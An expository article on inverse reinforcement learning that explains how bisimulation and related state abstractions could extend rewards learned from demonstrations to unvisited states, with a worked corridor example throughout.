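# Bisimulation-based state abstraction for reward generalisation in inverse reinforcement learning

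## Inverse reinforcement learning and the states no demonstration visits

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer the reward the agent is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL is useful when people can demonstrate a task more easily than they can score it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives robotic manipulation and language model alignment as examples.

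Demonstrations usually cover only some of the situations an agent could meet. This matters for AI alignment because a system that optimises a reward learned from people will sooner or later act in situations nobody demonstrated, and its aims there depend on how the learned reward extends to them. One proposed remedy groups states that behave alike and learns a single reward for each group, so that evidence about one state applies to the whole group. The grouping uses a relaxed form of bisimulation. Under bisimulation, two states are equivalent if they have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group.

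### The decision model and the demonstrator

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward can depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the next state as well. A policy π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. V* and Q* denote the values under the best possible policy, and Q* satisfies the Bellman equation:

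Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

An action is optimal in s if no other action there has a higher Q*.

For example, an agent can be at the left end, in the middle or at the right end of a corridor that is either red or blue, which gives six states. The colour stays fixed for a whole episode, so the agent cannot move between red and blue states. It can move left or right, a move into an end wall leaves it where it is, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. In both colours, every step spent at the right end earns 1 and every other step earns 0. An agent that stays at the right end collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best value is 9 from the middle and 8.1 from the left end.

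*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as the problem of finding the reward that best explains a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given an MDP without its reward. Most methods assume that the transition probabilities are known. They also need an assumption about how the demonstrator, called the expert in the literature, chooses actions given the reward.

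The simplest assumption is an optimal expert, who takes only actions with the highest Q*. People make mistakes, however, and many methods assume a Boltzmann expert instead, who picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)):

Pr(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

At β = 0 this expert acts at random. As β grows, serious mistakes become rare and its behaviour approaches that of an optimal expert. Arora and Doshi divide Q* by β instead of multiplying by it as in the formula above. In the corridor, with β = 1, the Boltzmann expert behaves as follows.

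| Position | Q* of moving left | Q* of moving right | Probability of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 7.29 | 8.10 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 7.29 | 9.00 | 0.85 |
| Right end | 9.10 | 10.00 | 0.71 |

A similar model is the entropy-regularised expert, who earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives this expert's choice rule. It has the same exponential form but uses a "soft" Q-function, whose Bellman equation replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. The two experts therefore choose the same action with different probabilities under the same reward.

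Bayesian IRL builds on the Boltzmann expert. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it in 2007. They start from a prior distribution over reward functions and treat each observed action as evidence. Because they assume that the expert's policy does not change over time, the probabilities of the separate actions multiply:

Pr(R | D) ∝ Pr(R) × Π_(s,a)∈D Pr(a | s, R)

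D is the set of demonstrated state–action pairs. Suppose the expert walks once through the red corridor from the left end to the right end and then pushes right again, producing three pairs. Under a reward of 1 at the red right end, this behaviour has a probability of about 0.42 (the product of the last column of the table). Under a reward of 1 at the red left end, it has a probability of about 0.014. If the two rewards had equal prior probability, the first has a posterior probability of about 97%.

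For realistic numbers of states, the posterior has no convenient formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm takes a random walk over a grid of reward vectors and recomputes the optimal policy only when a step changes that policy. On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, its rewards and policies were substantially closer to the true ones than those of an earlier, non-Bayesian algorithm.

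### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is always large, and it always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under that reward. Later work studied the set itself. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) trace this step to Metelli and co-workers in 2021 and define the feasible set as all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal.

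Let l, m and r be the rewards at the left end, middle and right end of the red corridor, and let every episode begin at its left end. An expert who walks to the right end and stays there is optimal exactly when m ≤ r and l ≤ 0.1m + 0.9r, so these two conditions define the feasible set. A reward of zero everywhere meets both conditions, as does a reward of 100 in the middle and at the right end with zero at the left end. Neither condition involves the blue corridor, so any reward there is feasible.

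The Boltzmann model removes some of this freedom. Under the zero reward, a Boltzmann expert moves at random, and the three demonstrated steps have a probability of 1/8, compared with 0.42 under the true reward. After ten identical passes, the odds favour the true reward over the zero reward by about 170,000 to 1.

Some ambiguity remains even so. Potential shaping takes any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. After discounting, the Φ(s′) term added at each step cancels with the one subtracted at the next, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same whatever the agent does. For example, let Φ be 1 in the middle of the corridor and 0 at the ends. Shaping then adds 0.9 to the reward for stepping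 into the middle and subtracts 1 for stepping out. An agent that passes through gains 0.9 and then loses 1 discounted by 0.9, for a net change of zero, although someone reading the shaped reward might mistake the middle for a subgoal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any transformation other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number may change which policies are optimal, unless one knows more about the MDP.

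Shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, so the Boltzmann expert's choices do not change either. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that when β is known, two rewards produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by shifts of reward among possible next states that leave the expected reward unchanged. They regard this ambiguity as harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, because all the candidate rewards give the same ranking of policies there. But their theorem assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy in every state. Missing demonstrations cause a separate ambiguity, which can leave candidate rewards with completely different optimal policies.

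### What remains of the prior at an unvisited state

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) work out what a fixed dataset can determine when the expert is optimal. The original definition of the feasible set required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, which no dataset can establish for states it does not cover. They require only that the policy be optimal from the starting distribution, and prove that the actions a reward makes optimal outside the states the expert reaches do not affect whether that reward is feasible. They also point out that feasibility is a weak condition, since a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for everything else always satisfies it. In the blue corridor, where nobody recorded an expert action, that reward gives −1 for every move and no reason to prefer one to another.

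More demonstrators can help. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) intersect the feasible sets of several imperfect demonstrators and show that the joint set can only shrink as data arrive. One of their two recovery guarantees does not require a near-optimal demonstrator, but it does require sufficient coverage, which the blue corridor lacks.

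The Bayesian version has the same gap. When nothing else is known, Ramachandran and Amir suggest drawing the reward of each state independently from the same distribution. Split the corridor's reward into a red part and a blue part. No action leads from red to blue, so Q* in the red states depends on the red part alone, and so does the probability of every red demonstration. The posterior then factorises:

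Pr(R_red, R_blue | D) ∝ [Pr(R_red) × Pr(D | R_red)] × Pr(R_blue)

The second factor is still the blue prior. Ten thousand more passes through the red corridor would sharpen only the first factor.

This exact result depends on the two corridors being disconnected. An unvisited state keeps its prior only if its reward cannot affect Q* in any demonstrated state. Suppose the expert starts in the red middle and steps right, so the red left end is never visited. If the right end has reward 1 and the left end has reward 0, the Boltzmann expert steps right with probability 0.85. If the left end has reward 2 instead, the probability falls to 0.07. A single step right therefore favours a left-end reward of 0 over 2 by about 11 to 1. This evidence weakens with distance, because discounting shrinks the influence of remote rewards, and it concerns only states the expert could have reached but chose not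 to.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. In the blue corridor, independent, identical priors give every state the same mean reward, so all policies tie. A learner that breaks the tie by always moving left earns 0, 0 and 1 from the three blue positions, where the expert would earn 8.1, 9 and 10. Arora and Doshi call the gap between these values, measured under the true reward, the inverse learning error. The same learner can have zero error in the red corridor, so a test on held-out red trajectories would not reveal the problem.

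Ramachandran and Amir also describe a prior that does not treat the rewards of different states as independent. In adventure games, where an agent collects treasure and avoids traps, they expect states that differ in one feature to have related rewards. For example, whether a door is locked matters little once the agent has the treasure. They encode this expectation in an Ising prior, a formula from the physics of magnets that couples the rewards of neighbouring states. Evidence about visited states can then inform reward estimates for unvisited ones, provided that someone has specified which states are neighbours.

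### Three meanings of generalisation

When people say that an IRL method "generalises", they can mean quite different abilities. The blue corridor is an example of the most modest one, which is inferring rewards for unvisited states of the same environment. The learner knows that these states exist and how actions work in them, and lacks only evidence about their reward.

A different problem arises when the states stay the same but the transition probabilities change, for example when the corridor floor becomes slippery and one move in five fails. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, consider a reward more transferable than a policy here, since even a small change in noise can make a learned policy unusable without changing the goal. That argument concerns the expert's true reward, but a learned reward can differ from it by transformations that were harmless only under the old dynamics. Skalse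 and Abate show that behaviour in one environment cannot guarantee that a reward learned from it gives the right optimal policies in another.

A new environment may also have states that the old one did not contain, such as a green corridor or one with five positions. A reward stored as a table has no entry for them. Arora and Doshi describe this task as "extending" the reward to new states, which requires some description that old and new states share. Success at one of these tasks is no evidence of success at the others, since a method can assign correct rewards throughout the blue corridor and still be unable to assign any in the green one.

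State abstraction is the most direct way to handle unvisited states in a known environment. An abstraction is a map φ that sends each state to a class, and the learner treats all states in a class as the same. In the corridor, φ can drop the colour and keep the position, which turns six states into three. A red demonstration at the middle position then also counts as a demonstration at the blue middle, and the posterior favours the blue right end as much as the red one. As a prior, the abstraction makes rewards perfectly correlated within a class and leaves them independent between classes, which is a stronger assumption than the Ising prior's partial coupling.

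Inverse reinforcement learning also takes less work with fewer states. For a uniform prior over suitably scaled rewards, Ramachandran and Amir's bound on the number of sampling steps grows with the square of the number of states, so halving the states by merging the two colours cuts the bound to a quarter. In small, finite MDPs, the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set also grows at most quadratically with the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, efficient estimation is impossible when the state space is large or continuous.

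In one line of their survey, Arora and Doshi write that "BIRL [Bayesian IRL] with bisimulation achieves improved generalization by partitioning the state space". They give no numbers for the improvement and cite a single study. In their three-state example, two states have similar actions and transitions, so an action demonstrated in one implies that the same action is optimal in the other. This inference holds if the expert values the two states alike. If the expert in the corridor dislikes the blue right end, dropping the colour produces a confident error that no number of red demonstrations will reveal.

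## Bisimulation and its relaxed forms

Treating the red and blue corridors as one is safe only if they give the same rewards and moves have the same effects in both. Bisimulation is a test for this requirement that applies to any MDP. If two states pass it, any fixed sequence of actions has the same probability of producing each sequence of rewards from either state.

Bisimulation comes from computer science, where a transition system describes a program or machine as a set of states joined by labelled moves. According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023), Milner and Park introduced bisimulation around 1980 for systems without probabilities, and Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic systems in 1991. Larsen and Skou also described the equivalence through tests that an outside observer could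 run. Deng and Feng's *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence* gives an elementary proof that, for finite processes, two states are bisimilar exactly when no such test distinguishes them. Givan, Dean and Greig extended bisimulation to MDPs in 2003, mainly by adding rewards.

### The two conditions

Take a partition of the states into classes, and write P(C | s, a) for the total probability that action a in state s leads into class C. The partition is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy

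R(s, a) = R(t, a) for every action a (the reward condition)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every action a and every class C (the transition condition)

The transition condition compares classes, so two states can meet it even if their next states differ. Moving right from the red middle leads to the red right end, and moving right from the blue middle leads to the blue right end. The condition holds if the two right ends are in the same class.

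The definition checks a complete partition of the states, so it isn't circular even though the transition condition refers to the classes it is supposed to justify. The partition into six classes of one state each always passes, because each state matches itself. The partition into three classes, one per position, also passes. Among all the partitions that pass there is always a coarsest one, and two states are bisimilar if it puts them in the same class.

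Bisimilar states have the same optimal value, so the quotient MDP, whose states are the bisimulation classes, keeps all the information needed for planning. In the corridor, the quotient MDP has three states. Its optimal policy can be lifted to the original MDP by giving each of the six original states the action of its class, and the lifted policy is also optimal.

### Partition refinement

A simple procedure finds the coarsest bisimulation without checking every possible partition, which would take far too long. Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) adapted it from methods for shrinking finite automata. Even-Dar and Mansour's *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* describes the version of Givan, Dean and Greig, which starts with the coarsest partition that satisfies the reward condition and splits classes until the transition condition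 holds too. A class is stable with respect to another if, for each action, all its members have the same probability of moving into that other class. The procedure splits an unstable class into the largest stable pieces.

On the two-colour corridor with reward 1 at both right ends, it runs as follows.

1. Splitting by reward gives two classes. One contains the two right ends, which pay 1, and the other contains the remaining four states, which pay 0.
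2. The four-state class is unstable with respect to the right ends. Moving right takes an agent there with probability 1 from either middle and with probability 0 from either left end. The class splits into the two middles and the two left ends.
3. Every class is now stable. Moving left from a middle always leads to a left end, moving left from a right end always leads to a middle, and so on for the other moves, in red and blue alike. The procedure stops with three classes of two states.

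The procedure must stop, because every split adds a class and there cannot be more classes than states. It separates two states only when no bisimulation puts them in the same class, so the order of the splits does not affect the result.

### Why exact equality is brittle

If the blue right end gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, the reward step puts the two right ends in separate classes and the other four states in a third. Moving right from the red middle leads to the red right end, which none of the other three states in that class can reach in one move, so the red middle splits off. The blue middle splits off in the same way. The two left ends now lead to middles in different classes, so they separate too, and each of the six states ends up in its own class.

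The size of the difference does not matter. A blue reward of 0.999999 has the same effect, and in a corridor with a thousand positions, this one difference would separate all thousand pairs. Red demonstrations would then again contribute nothing to IRL in the blue corridor, even though the expert should behave identically in both corridors.

Transition probabilities cause the same problem. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) gives an example in which two states move to a rewarding state with probabilities p and q. If the reward is zero, all the states are bisimilar, but with any nonzero reward, however small, the first two are bisimilar only if p equals q exactly. A tiny change in the reward can therefore split a class. In practice the probabilities are usually estimates. If one move in five fails in both corridors, a learner that tries 100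 moves in each might record 21 failures in red and 19 in blue, and would then conclude that no red state matches any blue one.

### Approximate bisimulation

The obvious repair is to allow small differences. In an (ε_R, ε_T)-approximate bisimulation, any two states s and t in the same class satisfy, for every action a,

|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| ≤ ε_R

Σ_C |P(C | s, a) − P(C | t, a)| ≤ ε_T

If the reward at the blue right end is 0.9, grouping the six states by position gives a (0.1, 0)-approximate bisimulation, because rewards within a class differ by at most 0.1 and the transition probabilities between classes match exactly. Suppose moves in the blue corridor also fail with probability 0.05, leaving the agent in place. Moving right from the blue middle then leads to a right end with probability 0.95 and back to a middle with probability 0.05, compared with 1 and 0 from the red middle. The two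 differences of 0.05 sum to 0.1, so ε_T must be at least 0.1.

*Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997) proposed this kind of relaxation with one tolerance for both conditions, applied to each target class separately instead of to the sum of the differences. Even-Dar and Mansour showed that this can merge states with very different values. In their example, one state leads to n successors with probability 1/n each, and a second state leads to n different successors with the same probabilities. The chance of reaching any particular successor differs by only 1/n between the two states, so a tolerance of 1/n allows a merger, even though one state leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to no reward. As n grows, the tolerance can shrink towards zero while the gap between the two states' values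 stays the same. The summed difference is 2, the largest possible value, so the summed condition rules out the merger.

An approximate partition does not determine a single quotient MDP, because states in the same class can have different rewards and transition probabilities. Ferns and colleagues average over the class, which would give the merged right end a reward of 0.95 and a value of 9.5. Even-Dar and Mansour pick an arbitrary member to represent the class. Dean and colleagues keep the range of each parameter, so the merged right end has a reward between 0.9 and 1, and a modified form of value iteration computes bounds on value from these ranges. Here the bounds are 9 and 10, the actual values of the blue and red right ends.

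### Bisimulation metrics

The tolerances ε_R and ε_T describe a single step. They do not show how much a difference of 0.1 matters if it recurs on every step, or if it lies many moves away. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup therefore replaced the yes-or-no equivalence with a distance that takes the future into account. In the form that Castro uses in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), the distance d solves

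d(s, t) = max_a [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is the discounted difference between where the action leads from s and from t. Ferns and colleagues give the two terms adjustable weights and suggest 1 − γ and γ, which would multiply every distance given below by 0.1.

W_d is the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance between two probability distributions. One distribution can be pictured as piles of earth and the other as holes of the same total volume. Moving a unit of earth from state x to state y takes d(x, y) units of work, and the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to fill all the holes. For example, one distribution might put probability ½ on each of the red middle and the red right end, and the other ½ on each of the matching blue states. If the blue right end gives a reward of 0.9,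 moving middle to middle and right end to right end takes 0.95 units of work, using the distances worked out below. Swapping the destinations takes 5, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.95.

This calculation isn't needed in the corridor itself, because every move has only one possible outcome. Each distribution puts all its probability on one next state, so W_d is just the distance between the two next states, as Castro notes for deterministic MDPs.

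Since d appears on both sides of the equation, we solve it iteratively. We start with a distance of zero between all states, evaluate the right-hand side for every pair, substitute the results back in, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a unique solution, the fixed point. For matching red and blue positions, this gives the following distances.

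| Round | Right ends | Middles | Left ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.171 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.551 | 0.461 |
| Fixed point | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The fixed point can be checked by hand. If the agent keeps moving right at the right ends, the rewards differ by 0.1 on every step, so d = 0.1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 1.0. The middle states have the same reward and are one move from the right ends, so the distance between them is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. The left ends are one move further away, so their distance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving left would give a smaller number in each case, so moving right determines the maximum.

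These distances equal the differences in optimal value. The red positions have optimal values of 10, 9 and 8.1 and the blue ones 9, 8.1 and 7.29, so the differences are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.81. Ferns and colleagues proved that, after allowing for the weights, two states' optimal values never differ by more than the distance between the states. This makes the metric useful for abstraction, since states that are close together must have nearly equal optimal values.

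### Distances under one policy

States with similar values can still be far apart, because the maximum in the definition covers every action, including those no sensible agent would take. The middle and right end of the red corridor differ in value by 1, but their distance is about 5.26. If two agents start in these positions and alternate between moving left and moving right in step with each other, the one that started at the right end earns 1 on every second step and the other earns nothing, so the discounted differences add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26.

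Castro calls this pessimism and proposes an on-policy metric that compares states under a single policy π. It replaces the reward of each action with the average reward under π, replaces the transition probabilities in the same way, and drops the maximum:

d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ W_(d^π)(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t))

Under the policy of always moving right, the distance between the red middle and the red right end falls from 5.26 to 1.0, which again equals the value gap. Castro proved that V^π(s) and V^π(t) never differ by more than d^π(s, t).

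This guarantee holds only for the chosen policy. Under the policy of always moving left, the left end and the middle of the red corridor are at distance 0, because both give zero reward and lead to the left end. Their optimal values, however, are 8.1 and 9. A learner with demonstrations would naturally use the expert's policy as π, but the demonstrations show that policy only in the states the expert visited.

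### Matching actions with different labels

Both metrics have trouble with symmetry, in different ways. Suppose the blue corridor is a mirror image of the red one, with its reward of 1 at the left end. The two pose the same problem with left and right exchanged, but bisimulation compares moving right in one with moving right in the other, so partition refinement again ends with six separate states. The red right end and the blue left end, each worth 10, are at distance 9, since an agent that always moves right earns 1 forever from the first and only once from the second. The on-policy metric can avoid this comparison if π moves right in red and left in blue, but someone must supply that policy first.

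An MDP homomorphism handles the symmetry by relabelling the actions. It consists of a map f from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a map g_s from the actions available in s to abstract actions. Write R̄ and P̄ for the rewards and transition probabilities of the abstract MDP. The maps must satisfy

R(s, a) = R̄(f(s), g_s(a))

P(states that f sends to x | s, a) = P̄(x | f(s), g_s(a)) for every abstract state x

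In the mirrored corridor, f pairs the blue left end with the red right end, and g_s exchanges left and right in the blue states only, so three abstract states are enough. If g_s leaves every action unchanged, the two conditions are those of bisimulation. Ravindran and Barto, who introduced the concept in 2001, proved that Q*(s, a) equals the abstract Q-value of g_s(a) in f(s). They also proved that an optimal abstract policy remains optimal when translated back into the original actions.

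Rosas argues in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) that such relabelling is needed more often than not. In walking, for example, advancing the free leg means commanding the right leg when the left is planted, and the left leg when the right is planted. A learner that uses demonstrations has to relabel the actions in them too, so a demonstration of moving right in the red corridor would count as a demonstration of moving left in the mirrored blue corridor.

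Lax bisimulation is the corresponding relaxation and has its own metric. This metric matches each action in s with the most similar action in t, and vice versa. The distance between the states is the largest difference between any action and its closest match. Castro illustrates this with two states in which one action gives a reward of K on every step and the other gives nothing, but the rewarding action is labelled a in one state and b in the other. With γ = 0.9, both states have a value of 10K. Their ordinary bisimulation distance is also 10K, while their lax distance is 0. The lax metric still depends on bad actions, however, so Castro's complaint about pessimism also applies to it.

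### From distances to classes

Any of these distances can produce a partition if a learner merges states that lie within some ε of one another, but being within ε is not a transitive relation. Suppose we add a violet corridor whose right end gives a reward of 0.95, halfway between red and blue. Its right end is then 0.5 from each of theirs, which are 1.0 apart. With ε = 0.5, violet belongs with both red and blue, but red and blue do not belong together. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) states the general rule for a closely related notion: if s and t match within ε₁, and t and u match within ε₂, then s and u are sure to match only within ε₁ + ε₂. A long chain of small differences can therefore connect states that have little in common.

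Each violet state must belong to a class, but ε alone does not determine which one. Ferns and colleagues choose certain states as seeds and group each seed with the states within ε of it. If the violet states are the seeds, all three colours merge and the nine states form three classes. If they start from the red states instead, violet merges with red and blue remains separate, which makes six classes. Red demonstrations then inform the blue corridor only in the first partition, although the MDP, the metric and ε are the same in both. Within a class, two states that are each within ε of the seed can be 2ε apart.

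Approximate partition refinement has the same problem. Dean and colleagues describe a class with three groups of states, in which the middle group could join either neighbour and both choices give equally few classes. The better choice may depend on later splits elsewhere, and splitting one class can make another stable. Their algorithm chooses arbitrarily, so raising ε can produce more classes, though never more than exact bisimulation would.

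### Coarser abstractions

Bisimulation keeps more distinctions than an agent needs to act well. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman ordered five exact abstractions from finest to coarsest, starting with bisimulation. Each merges all the states that the one before it merges, and possibly more. The table gives the smallest number of classes for the two-colour corridor.

| States in one class must share | Both right ends pay 1 | Blue right end pays 0.9 |
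|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between classes (bisimulation) | 3 | 6 |
| Q-values of all actions, for every policy that depends only on the class | 3 | 6 |
| Optimal Q-values of all actions | 3 | 6 |
| A best action and its Q-value | 3 | 4 |
| A best action | 1 | 1 |

If states only need to share a best action, they can all form one class in both versions, because moving right is optimal everywhere. The four classes in the 0.9 version arise because the red middle and the blue right end both have a value of 9, while the red left end and the blue middle both have a value of 8.1.

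These coarser groupings are attractive for planning but risky for a method that learns one reward per class. The red middle has a reward of 0 and the blue right end has a reward of 0.9. A class that contains both can still lead to the correct action, moving right, but no single reward is correct for both. Of the five abstractions, only bisimulation guarantees that all states in a class have the same reward.

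In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2016), Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman relax two of the five, bisimulation and the grouping by optimal Q-values, by allowing differences of up to ε. They also study a grouping that looks well suited to demonstrations, in which states share a class if a Boltzmann distribution over their Q-values gives each action nearly the same probability. A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 behaves almost identically in such states. In the red corridor, that expert moves right with probability 0.69 at the left end and 0.71 at the right end, so a tolerance of 0.02 would merge the two, although one has reward 0 and the other has reward 1. Abel and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from this grouping, but only if the sums of exponentiated Q-values are also close, and here they are roughly 4,800 and 31,000. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence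 of similar reward, even when the expert's action probabilities are known exactly.

### Computing costs

Exact bisimulation takes the least computation of these. Ferns and colleagues report that partition refinement takes on the order of |A||S|³ operations for an MDP stored as a table, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Many large MDPs are too big to store as tables, so their designers describe each state by a list of variables instead. Dean and colleagues note that the splitting operations are then NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles every case efficiently.

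Allowing a tolerance makes the problem harder, even for an MDP stored as a table. Even-Dar and Mansour proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an approximate partition with at most K classes exists. Their proof treats the rewards of a state's actions as the coordinates of a point, so finding the smallest partition amounts to finding the best clustering of points, which was already known to be hard. They also give an efficient algorithm with a weaker guarantee. For 10,000 states, it either finds a partition with no more classes than the optimum but up to 100 times the tolerance, or returns the original MDP unchanged. It does the latter only when even the best partition could not shrink the MDP by a factor of more than about 200.

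The metric avoids this search, but turning it into a partition again requires choosing clusters. Ferns, Castro and colleagues, in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, identify the Wasserstein distance as the computationally intensive part. Each round solves one transport problem for every action and every pair of states, which takes on the order of |A||S|⁴ log|S| operations. The number of rounds depends on γ and the accuracy required. In the corridor, bringing the error below 0.01 takes 44 rounds.

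Ferns and colleagues tried a shortcut that first computes the exact bisimulation classes, then measures how much two states differ in the probability they place on each class. On a grid of 25 cells it ran between 100 and 10,000 times faster than the full metric. For γ = 0.9, however, it jumped from merging nothing to merging everything as ε increased. This happens because the shortcut ignores how similar two classes are, as the corridor shows. With the blue right end at 0.9, every state is its own class, and the shortcut places the red left end at distance 0.9 from both the blue left end and the red middle. The full metric, with the same weights, gives 0.08 and 0.47.

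Computing the metric for a deterministic MDP doesn't require solving transport problems, so each round takes only one comparison for each action and pair of states. For this case, Castro proved that updating the distances from randomly sampled pairs of transitions also converges to the true metric, and he trained neural networks to approximate it when there are too many states to list. All of these procedures, from partition refinement to sampling, need the reward as an input, but in inverse reinforcement learning the reward is unknown.

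## Defining equivalent states when the reward is unknown

This makes the method circular. A red demonstration should count as evidence about the blue right end only if the two right ends give the same reward, but the purpose of grouping the states was to infer the blue reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this circularity because the agent receives rewards as it acts. Current methods still depend on these rewards. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), for example, trains its state representation partly to predict the current reward. An IRL learner has only the states, the transition probabilities and the demonstrations, so it must drop the reward condition or replace it.

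### The collapse into one class

Dropping the reward condition fails because all states can then be treated as equivalent. If a single class S contains every state, then every action leads from every state into S with probability 1, so the only remaining condition, the transition condition, holds for every pair of states.

If an agent has seen only zero rewards, every pair of states satisfies the reward condition, just as if there were no such condition. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022) prove in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* that bisimulation then merges all states. This single class is always the coarsest bisimulation, which is the one of interest in *DeepMDP* (2019). Partition refinement stops before its first split, and the bisimulation metric puts every pair of states at distance 0.

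If a learner puts all six states of the two-colour corridor in one class, it can infer only a single reward for all of them. Every policy is then optimal, and the demonstrations are equally probable whatever that reward is. The learner therefore loses the evidence about the red corridor and cannot extend it to the blue one.

Comparing individual next states instead of classes would prevent the collapse, but no two states in the corridor have the same next state for both actions, so nothing would merge. The useful partitions lie between these extremes. These are all the partitions of the corridor that meet the transition condition:

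| Number of classes | Partition | Rewards it can express |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All states together | The same reward everywhere |
| 2 | By colour | One reward per colour |
| 3 | By position | One reward per position, equal in red and blue |
| 4 | One corridor as a single class, the other fully split (two versions) | One reward for the first corridor, any rewards in the second |
| 6 | Every state alone | Any reward |

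A partition that meets the transition condition is a bisimulation for exactly those rewards that are constant on its classes. Choosing a partition before the reward is known therefore determines which rewards the learner can infer.

### Known features

Designers often describe states by features, such as a robot's position or whether a door is locked. If the reward depends only on certain known features, those features can replace the reward in partition refinement. The learner groups states that match on those features and then splits the classes until the transition condition holds. States in the same class still match on those features, so the partition is a bisimulation for every reward that depends only on them. The learner can compute this partition before seeing any demonstrations.

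In the corridor, the only feature needed is whether the agent is at a right end. Refinement then proceeds exactly as it did with a reward of 1 at both right ends, and produces the three position classes. If colour is the only feature, refinement stops at two classes, and no reward on those classes can explain why the expert walks to the right. If the features include both position and colour, all six states stay separate, and the learner can infer nothing about the blue states from the red demonstrations. Leaving out a relevant feature can therefore merge states that should be separate, and including an irrelevant one can keep equivalent states apart.

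If the assumption about features is right, equal features imply equal rewards, without any check on transitions. The transition condition instead lets the learner compute the expert's Q-values on the quotient MDP.

IRL methods already use features to assign rewards to unvisited states. For example, Arora and Doshi describe a Gaussian process method that predicts these rewards from the states' features, without grouping states by their transitions. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related idea to compare abstractions of two MDPs whose rewards are weighted sums of known "outcome" functions, but it transfers skills rather than inferring rewards. IRL could refine feature classes by their transitions and still stay close to existing practice.

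### The expert's actions

Demonstrations show what the expert does, so another option is to group states by the expert's behaviour. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, take the on-policy bisimulation metric and replace the difference in reward with a difference between optimal policies:

d*(s, t) = Dist(π*(s), π*(t)) + γ W_(d*)(P^π*(· | s), P^π*(· | t))

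When there are finitely many actions, Dist is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues argue that comparing states by reward can separate states that call for the same behaviour and group together states that call for different behaviour. If the blue right end gives a reward of 0.9, it is 1.0 away from the red right end under the reward-based metric but 0 away under the metric based on Dist, because moving right is optimal in both.

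Their main theorem concerns an agent that, in a new environment, copies the optimal action from the most similar state in a familiar one. The discounted total of its disagreements with the optimal policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance between its starting state and the most similar familiar state. For γ = 0.9, the factor is 19 and the total can never exceed 10, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.53.

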